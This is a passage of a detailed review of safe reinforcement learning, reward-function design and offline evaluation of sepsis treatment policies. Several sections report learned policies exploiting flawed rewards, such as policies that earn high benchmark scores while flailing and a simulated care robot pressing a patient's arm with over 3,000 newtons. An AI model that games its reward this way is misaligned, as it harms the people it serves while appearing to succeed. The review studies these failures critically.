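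Designers also have to write the cost function, and Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints therefore only move the problem of writing a correct reward to writing a correct cost function. They reply that a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, so designers may be able to reuse it across tasks. This is a conjecture, and it suits collisions better than medicine, where designers can omit deaths from a cost function as easily as from a reward.

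### What an average can hide

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per patient. One treatment gives every patient a cost of 0.1, such as mild nausea. Another does no harm to 99 patients in 100 and gives the remaining one a cost of 10, such as organ damage. The second treatment's expected cost is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so both treatments meet the limit, and the algorithm will choose whichever earns more reward.

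*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises expected-cost limits because they can permit rare but catastrophic failures. Other kinds of limit would distinguish the two treatments. A designer could require that no more than one patient in 1,000 suffers a cost of 5 or more, a limit the second treatment exceeds tenfold. Or the designer could limit the average cost among the worst-off 5% of patients, which is 0.1 for the first treatment and 2 for the second. However, estimating how often a rare disaster happens requires far more patients than estimating an average.

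Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that clinical systems may need rules that block particular actions, along with clinicians who can overrule the system. Zhao also warns against expressing a strict medical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because a system that maximises total reward can violate the prohibition when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

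### Violations during training

A reinforcement learning agent can cause serious damage during training even if its final policy is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to measure this damage. In its simulated tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes with every run, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

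Ray and colleagues trained several methods on 18 of these tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps in each run of 1,000. They compared the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that did not account for unsafe steps. Adding a multiplier to PPO reduced the excess over the limit to 2.6% of PPO's by the end of training, but it also reduced the reward to 24% of PPO's. For the four-legged robot, the hardest to control, the reward fell to essentially zero, so the robot was safe mainly because it had not learned the task. Another method, designed to respect the limit at every update, kept 78% of PPO's reward but also 59% of its excess.

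The researchers also counted unsafe steps over all of training, and recommended that others do the same. With the multiplier, unsafe steps were about a quarter as frequent as with plain PPO. That is a large improvement, but the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged exactly the permitted 2.5% throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

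The trade-off remains seven years later. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods and plain PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. The table shows six of the eight. A method wins a setting if it earns the most reward while staying within the limit.

| Method | How it treats cost | Settings within the limit | Wins out of 24 |
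|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier, with damping | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change to the policy | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

The method that stayed within the limit most often rarely earned the most reward, and the method with the most wins broke the limit in more than a quarter of settings. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tasks based on Safety Gym, where two rival methods earned more reward but failed to find a policy within the limit.

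Final scores also leave out violations earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods through training on the easiest level. In a task where a humanoid robot had to run without breaking a speed limit, all four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. In two navigation tasks, every method had noticeable violations, because the robot first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

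Each of these policies trained for 500 million steps. If each step were a five-minute insulin decision, as in Pan and colleagues' simulator, training one policy would take about 4,800 patient-years of treatment. The robots did worse when they learned from camera images instead of direct measurements. No method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the robots earned less reward and found it harder to stay within the limit.

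Tomilin and colleagues found that with three training runs per method, the margin of error was about 40% of the average score. Ray and colleagues had used three runs per task in 2019. The gap they found between constrained and unconstrained training is too large for this error to matter much, but rankings among similar methods are much less certain.

### Rules that block an action

A shield stops the system from taking dangerous actions, whereas a multiplier only makes them less attractive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that rejects or changes an unsafe action before it reaches the environment. The shield leaves permitted actions alone and replaces any other action with a permitted one, such as the one the system rates highest.

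In the example with ten actions, a correct shield would reduce the number of times the system takes the dangerous action from ten to zero, and the system could explore the other nine instead. But the system was supposed to learn which action was dangerous by exploring, and a shield's designers need to know this beforehand. They also need to know which harmless-looking actions lead to a position with no safe way out.

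*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that converts a simulated grid containing lava into a mathematical model, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks the risky actions throughout training. This works because the simulator's rules supply all the probabilities, but nobody has such rules for a patient.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities from samples instead. For each one, they calculate a range that very probably contains the true value, and build a shield that is safe even for the worst values in those ranges. The shield meets the chosen safety level with high confidence during and after training.

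Such a guarantee takes a lot of data. If someone tries an action ten times without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as 31%. This figure comes from the standard formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, with 95% confidence for a single estimate.

| Trials without an accident | Highest risk still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% |

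In the opening example, the random explorer tried each action about ten times. The requirement is stricter than the table suggests because the confidence level must hold for all the estimates together. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to construct a shield. Agents using shields built from simple averages of the samples often earned good rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were limited.

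All these samples came from a simulator. Collecting them in a hospital would mean trying every action on patients in every condition, exposing them to the harm the shield is meant to prevent. Newer methods relax some of the requirements but still have this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a shield that needs neither a complete model of the environment nor a backup controller, but it still has to learn the risk of whole skills from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield as new data arrive, but some of those data have to come from actions the shield doesn't currently allow, which again creates a tradeoff between safety and exploration.

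Oh and colleagues came closest to training a system without accidents. Before a simulated car takes an action, their filter simulates that action followed by 100 steps of a fallback policy. If the car can stop safely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of the unfiltered methods. They also prove that a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could make a later failure unavoidable, doesn't reduce the best long-run reward among safe policies.

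However, the count of zero violations covers only the training on the tasks, which took 100,000 and 150,000 steps. Oh and colleagues had first trained the fallback policy for 2 million simulated steps. A simpler filter, which relied on a learned estimate of whether each state was safe, allowed some violations. The best filter also depended on a stationary car being safe, and intensive care has no equivalent action that is always safe.

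A perfect shield would not correct a flawed reward function. Even if the shield blocked every overdose, a policy trained only to reduce pain could still choose badly among the permitted doses.

### Exploring on people

Some health researchers let systems explore on people in settings where a wrong action does little harm. In the HeartSteps trials, a mobile app encourages physical activity, and Oralytics does something similar for toothbrushing. At each decision point, the algorithm calculates a probability of sending a message, then sends one with that probability. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum for this probability, so the algorithm can favour what seems to work, but the probability never reaches 0 or 1.

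Suppose the probability of sending a message is kept between 0.2 and 0.8, and an app decides whether to send one twice a day for ten weeks. Over those 140 decisions, each person will, on average, get at least 28 messages and have at least 28 occasions without one, regardless of the algorithm's estimates. Because the app keeps using both options, the algorithm can recover from an early mistake, and researchers can later estimate whether the messages had any effect.

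Exploring is acceptable here because the worst action is an unwanted message, which the person can ignore. People can also consent beforehand and leave the trial. However, Zhao notes that repeated messages can become a burden or lose their effect. The reward is also often a short-term measure of behaviour, so a system can explore safely and still learn to optimise for the wrong outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly riskier use. The system adjusts exercise, drinking and toilet routines for men recovering from prostate surgery, for example by adding 15 minutes of pelvic-floor training. It usually recommends the action with the best estimated result but occasionally picks another, always within preset safety ranges. A clinician reviews recommendations when the system's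 confidence is low or the patient has complex conditions.

In a three-month trial with 16 patients, the median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, but the trial had no control group, and many such patients improve with time. Fan and colleagues state that the system learned its estimates entirely from past records. The trial therefore suggests that limits and clinical review are workable, but it did not test whether a system can safely learn from its own experiments on patients.

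The same lower limit of 0.2 would be indefensible in intensive care. If it forced a system to give a treatment it rated as worse in 200 of 1,000 decisions, and each of those treatments raised the risk of death by 2 percentage points, about four more patients would die. Many intensive-care patients are also too ill to consent or refuse, and they can't ignore a drug once it has been given.

Doctors run randomised trials in intensive care when they are unsure which treatment is better. A learning system, however, explores when its own estimates are uncertain, so it may try a dose that every doctor on the ward would reject. Most medical researchers therefore train their systems on stored records instead.

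## Audits of published reward functions and studies of their designers

To find out how often designers accidentally write bad rewards, researchers have examined published reward functions and watched people write new ones. Most of this work concerns autonomous driving and simple games.

### Eight checks on 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from specialist driving venues. They tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described the task in print.

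They then applied eight checks. Failing one of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A run that people agree is worse but that earns more | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
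| Risk tolerance | More risk than people would accept | 0 of 9 rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that a policy learns because it pays | Nothing catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Changing the reward to make a learner do better | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
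| Incomplete description | Details of the task missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaped rewards encouraged habits that usually, but not always, go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to avoid this problem, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had such a guarantee. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is partly a matter of judgement, since nobody has written down the true reward for driving.

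For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. An extreme case is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. As they list it, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none.

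### How many crashes a reward allows

Two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but that doesn't mean their penalties were large enough. Every real trip carries some risk, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how dangerous driving would have to be before staying parked earned as much. If $p$ is the chance that a trip succeeds, this happens when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

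Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash -100. The two sides are equal when $p$ is one half, so driving earns more than parking as long as the car completes more than one trip per crash. To convert this into a distance, Knox and colleagues count each crash as half a trip:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

With 10 km trips, this reward allows a crash every 15 km. A designer who wanted at least 500,000 km between crashes would need about 50,000 successful trips for each crash. Since each success earns 100 points, the crash penalty would have to be about 5 million points.

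| Penalty for a crash | Successful trips per crash | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 15 km |
| 1,000 | 10 | 105 km |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 km |
| 5,000,000 | 50,000 | about 500,000 km |

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. The car gains 1 point for crossing, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second that passes. Waiting out the 20-second limit therefore loses 1 point. Ignoring the time penalty while driving, going scores better than waiting if the car averages more than 4.5 safe crossings per collision. At intersections where something blocked the view, the limit was 60 seconds, so waiting loses 3 points and going scores better above only 1.75 safe crossings per collision. The time penalty, which discourages dawdling, thus makes going the better choice at a higher risk of collision where the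 car can see least.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with rates of crashes reported to US police. Under even the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would count as acceptable. The drunk-driver rate is a rough estimate, because they multiplied the age group's crash rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, but an error in it could hardly explain a gap this large. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.

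### Whether a large penalty stops the car from moving

A designer might object that a crash penalty of 5 million would ruin the training. An untrained system crashes often, so it would correctly learn that staying parked is its best option and never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping, and the system finishes training on the right reward. They also point out that a penalty small enough to keep an unskilled policy moving would be too small for a more skilled one, so no fixed lenient penalty would suit all of training.

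The reply is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list it as a topic for future research. It also works better in a simulator than on a road, because the penalty would be too small at the stage when the car drives worst. The self-adjusting multipliers used in research on safe exploration had the same weakness.

Designers would still have to decide what the true penalty is. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used \$11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Other parts of a trip are harder to price. For example, a reward proportional to distance covered gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops people halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the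 second.

### Flawed rewards and the behaviour they produce

All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the learned driving, even though most of the rewards ranked a crash above staying parked. A designer who saw the car crashing on purpose would have changed the reward until the crashes stopped.

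The resulting reward may still be wrong. It produces acceptable driving with one algorithm and a certain amount of training, but longer training or a stronger learner may produce the behaviour that actually earns the most reward. Pan and colleagues saw this in their traffic simulator when they enlarged the networks.

Knox and colleagues counted flaws in the published reward functions of research systems. They did not count accidents or examine the reward functions of commercial self-driving cars.

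A later paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar flaws. Most of the driving rewards it reviewed add up terms such as safety and progress, with no way to give one priority when they conflict. Nine of the papers left out passengers' comfort. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The review covers several of the same papers as the earlier audit, so the two are not fully independent.

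Abouelazm and colleagues found no established method for validating a driving reward apart from the eight checks. They doubt that people can apply all eight by hand, since nobody can examine every traffic situation to see whether the reward encourages bad driving. They suggest using software that automatically generates dangerous situations.

### Experts writing rewards for a simple game

Trial and error is common outside driving too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and seven had seen their system exploit a loophole in it. Fifteen had started at least partly from a reward someone else had written, a practice that can spread flaws from one system to another.

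To study the effects, Booth and colleagues used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The system can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

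They first trained systems on 5,196 reward functions, using one simple algorithm with several settings for how much it discounts later rewards and how fast it learns. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting had little relation to their ranking under another. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If some reward functions were better than others whatever the settings, the rankings would have stayed much the same.

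The researchers also tried 107 rewards with four algorithms, and the correlations ranged from -0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the scores were closer, at roughly 139,000 and 15,000. Chance must account for some of the disagreement between rankings, since most averages came from only ten runs. But when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases from the first experiment 1,000 times each, the differences remained.

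They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the game's own score, with no shaping.

The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for the game. They describe these people as experts, but seven were advanced undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Each person had about an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and the four numbers. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score directly, so nobody needed shaping, but 29 of the 30 used it.

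Sixteen of the 30 designers submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the reward functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easier layouts could therefore have missed the fault.

Overfitting was common here as well. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person rejected a reward that scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. This test ignores which algorithm each person was using, so it shows that the final rewards worked poorly elsewhere but doesn't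 show that people chose badly for their own set-up.

### Judging single steps when the learner adds them up

The main cause of the invalid rewards was that people judged each state separately. About 25 of the 30 ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. But the system maximises the total reward over the whole run, so it may earn more from a mildly good state that it can stay in than from a very good one that is hard to reach.

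One participant scored the four possible states in a seemingly sensible order: 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and -1 for being both. But if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and never eat. A system that keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it reaches the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and it gains 0.7 per step compared with drinking, or about 7 points. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, which loses 1.3 per step compared with drinking, or 11.7 points, more than it gained by eating.

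Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up, and understanding this did not always help. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the system would stay at the water. The same person then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state and failed in the harder layouts. The mistake would be easy to repeat in medicine, where a reward of 1 point for every stable hour in hospital would favour long stays.

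The study covers one small game, and its designers had a true score to aim for, so they had a better chance of noticing an invalid reward than a hospital would.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Even when people can't write a good reward, they may be able to say which of two runs is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used such judgements to build a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, and the reward ranks the same runs by their returns. If neither ranking has ties, the score is

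$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It ranges from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it in endless tasks, provided the runs being compared begin the same way.

Their example is a car that gets a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, is worth 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would prefer the reverse. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 - 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

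This reward treats a crash on one trip in ten as acceptable, yet its score of 0.67 may look fairly good. The formula gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. It also detects only faults that appear in the runs chosen for comparison, so the same reward would have scored a perfect 1 if the set had left out the gamble.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the tool on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They chose the better reward 65% of the time without the tool's score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the tool's help. The "expert" ranking, however, came from the game's true score, which also determined which reward counted as better. The study therefore shows that people can use the tool when the ranking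 is right. A real doctor's ranking could be mistaken, or other doctors might disagree with it.

In a second study, which came closer to real design work, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. All 11 practitioners could see the returns their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the alignment score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

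The groups were so small that one or two people could have changed the result. The five people without the score had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Five values between 0 and 1 can only produce those figures if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The benefit is plausible, since the result was statistically significant and agrees with the first study, but its size is very uncertain.

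The tool also didn't save much work, since people adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models that maximise a smoothed version of the score directly. On three simulated control tasks, these did at least as well as models trained by the usual method.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward from a description of the task, but even a detailed description doesn't always produce a reward that aligns well with the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on the epidemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. In the insulin task with health as the true objective, a language model's reward had an average alignment score of 0.16 when the model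 received no description of the aims, and only 0.21 when it received a very detailed description based on the code of the true reward.

Their own method, called EARS, uses language models for smaller parts of the job and never runs the simulator while designing the reward:

1. One language model plays the people affected, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what matters in the task and write short programs that measure it, such as the share of a population in critical condition.
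2. The method invents outcomes by choosing a value for each measure. A person or a language model then says which of two invented outcomes is better, for example fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under milder rules.
3. From many such answers, the method calculates how much weight each measure should have.

The insulin score rose to 0.84 when a language model answered the questions from the same detailed description. EARS did better than direct prompting in most tests, but worse in one of the traffic tests. It added little where direct prompting already worked well.

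This approach could suit high-stakes uses because designers could examine a reward before anyone is exposed to a policy trained on it. But no people answered the questions in these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare invented outcomes, some of them impossible. They also measured only how well each reward ranked existing runs and did not train policies on the rewards, so the tests can't show whether a policy would exploit a loophole in them. Knox, who led the driving audit, also worked on the Booth study, the 2025 alignment score and EARS, so much of the evidence on reward design comes from overlapping teams.

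Most methods based on language models run the simulator, in effect automating trial and error. A language model writes several rewards, the method trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round for a robot that must press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and the resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

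The same paper compares six of these methods on equal terms and tests 30 choices that their designers might make. Only four clearly helped, and most of those were simple, such as keeping the best version of a policy from its training run or giving the language model a summary of earlier results. Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. Intuition seems unreliable for designing these methods, much as it was for the people who wrote rewards by hand.

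High scores did not guarantee good behaviour either. Two of the researchers watched videos of the policies and rated whether each did its task and whether it did so naturally. In a set of tasks for human-shaped robots, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed when they should have walked or crawled. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. The benchmark's reward, which people had written, was therefore flawed, as were the new rewards.

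In the most worrying case, a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The force is hard to see in a video. In this set of care tasks, raters' judgements of success correlated only weakly with the benchmark (0.36), compared with 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm. Some methods replace the benchmark score with a language model that watches video, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving such a model direct measurements of anything the camera can't show.

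## Studies of treatment policies learned from medical records

Hospital records show what happened to real patients, which an audit of a reward can't, but only under the treatment the doctors chose. A learned policy matters where it would have chosen a different treatment, and the records don't show what would have happened to the patient under that treatment.

The usual test case is sepsis, in which a severe infection makes organs fail. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They have to keep adjusting both, and they don't agree on the best doses.

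### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a system that learned doses of both treatments from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers took up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, divided them into four-hour blocks, and described the patient in each block with 48 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering method then sorted the blocks into 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment on how doctors respond to the system's advice. The policy recommends the same doses for every patient in a given state.

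The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and -100 if not. It therefore counted deaths after discharge, which many simpler rewards miss, but it was the same for a patient who survived with permanently damaged kidneys as for one who recovered fully.

The researchers built 500 versions of the model, chose one using patients they had held back, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. In that test, they estimated an average return of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. If those scores were plain averages of +100 for survival and -100 for death, the death rate would fall from about 22% to about 8%. Komorowski and colleagues also wrote that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed. It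 would be extraordinary if different doses of two existing treatments prevented more than half of the deaths, so the method behind the estimate should be examined closely.

### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has used

No patient had been treated by the AI Clinician, so the researchers estimated its return from the doctors' decisions. They used importance weighting, which gives a patient more weight if the new policy would have been likelier than the doctors to choose the treatment that patient got. For a patient who went through $T$ decisions, the weight is

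$$w = \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi(a_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_b(a_T \mid s_T)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing each action, and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' probability, which researchers must estimate from the records. The new policy's estimated return is the weighted average of the patients' actual returns.

Suppose doctors give drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%, regardless of their condition, and a new policy would do the reverse. The records cover ten patients.

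| Drug | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 8 |

Eight of the ten patients survived, so the survival rate under the doctors' treatment is 80%. The estimate for the new policy is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 4) ÷ 10, or 95%. But two patients account for 80% of the total weight. If one of them had died, the estimate for the new policy would have been 55%, compared with 70% for the doctors' treatment.

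The effective sample size measures this problem by estimating how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative as the weighted sample. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100 ÷ 32.5, or about three.

Longer treatments make the problem worse because the ratios multiply. If a policy recommends one particular dose at each decision, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. The AI Clinician covers 72 hours of treatment, with up to 18 decisions. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would still have a nonzero weight after 18 decisions, depending on how often doctors choose the recommended dose.

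| Agreement at each decision | Patients who still count |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,500 |
| 80% | about 180 |
| 70% | about 16 |
| 50% | fewer than 1 |

The estimate is therefore least reliable for the policies that differ most from current practice. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) makes this point under the heading "How big was that big data, really?" Komorowski and colleagues measured their uncertainty by redrawing the patients at random 2,000 times, but redrawing can't produce an outcome that the records lack. In the ten-patient example, no redrawn sample could include a death on drug B.

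*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an extreme case from a Korean registry of stroke patients. The study covered 44,894 patients and only two decisions for each, but the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients, partly because doctors rarely chose some of the treatments.

Researchers can avoid these weights by training a second model to predict the return a fixed policy would get from each state, working backwards from the recorded outcomes. This method, fitted Q-evaluation, uses far more of the data, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on the model. A cruder option is to use the learning system's own predicted returns. Because a policy picks the actions with the highest predictions, it often picks those that the system has overestimated. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these direct estimates were between 5 and 131 times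 as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

Zhao recommends reporting several kinds of estimate together, but warns that agreement among them isn't proof, because they share assumptions. One is that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

### Sicker patients receive more treatment

That assumption often fails because doctors choose treatments according to how sick a patient looks. Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome, which can make the treatment appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

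Suppose a drug prevents one death in five among both mildly and severely ill patients. Doctors give it to 10% of the mildly ill and 90% of the severely ill.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 900 | 288 (32%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 292 (29.2%) | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) |

The drug helps patients in each row, but overall, treated patients die more than three times as often as untreated patients. A system that could not tell the two groups apart would learn to withhold the drug.

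Researchers can compare similarly ill patients if the records show how ill each one was, but doctors also respond to things that nobody records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid loss that can't be measured electronically. A system might advise more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. The 2019 guidelines add that confounding is much harder to correct over a series of decisions than for a single one.

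Confounding can also make a policy look good. Komorowski and colleagues reported that patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's, and more often as the gap widened. Much simpler policies could produce the same pattern. For example, a policy of never giving vasopressors would match the doctors exactly on the mildest cases and differ most on the sickest, who get the largest doses, so deaths would again rise with the gap. The researchers compared the estimated returns of their policy with those of giving no drugs and of choosing doses at random. A similar comparison for the dose gaps would have shown how much of the pattern came from the severity of the illness.

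Outside criticism came quickly. Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained that the complexity of such studies and the size of their data sets had left many researchers with little oversight. Luo, Pan and Watkinson (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, criticised the wider field for inconsistent measures of success and a lack of simple baselines. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped create the AI Clinician, were aware of the difficulties and had worked on Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues' *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which came out in May 2018, before the AI Clinician paper.

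### A penalty for dangerous doses

The laboratory later tried to make the system safer by changing its reward. A safety engineer had noticed that no fixed rule stopped the AI Clinician from giving obviously dangerous advice (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues therefore defined four hazards with help from intensive-care doctors and checked how often the doctors in the Boston records had chosen the action each hazard involved (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022).

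| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of low fluid volume | No fluid | 53.8% |
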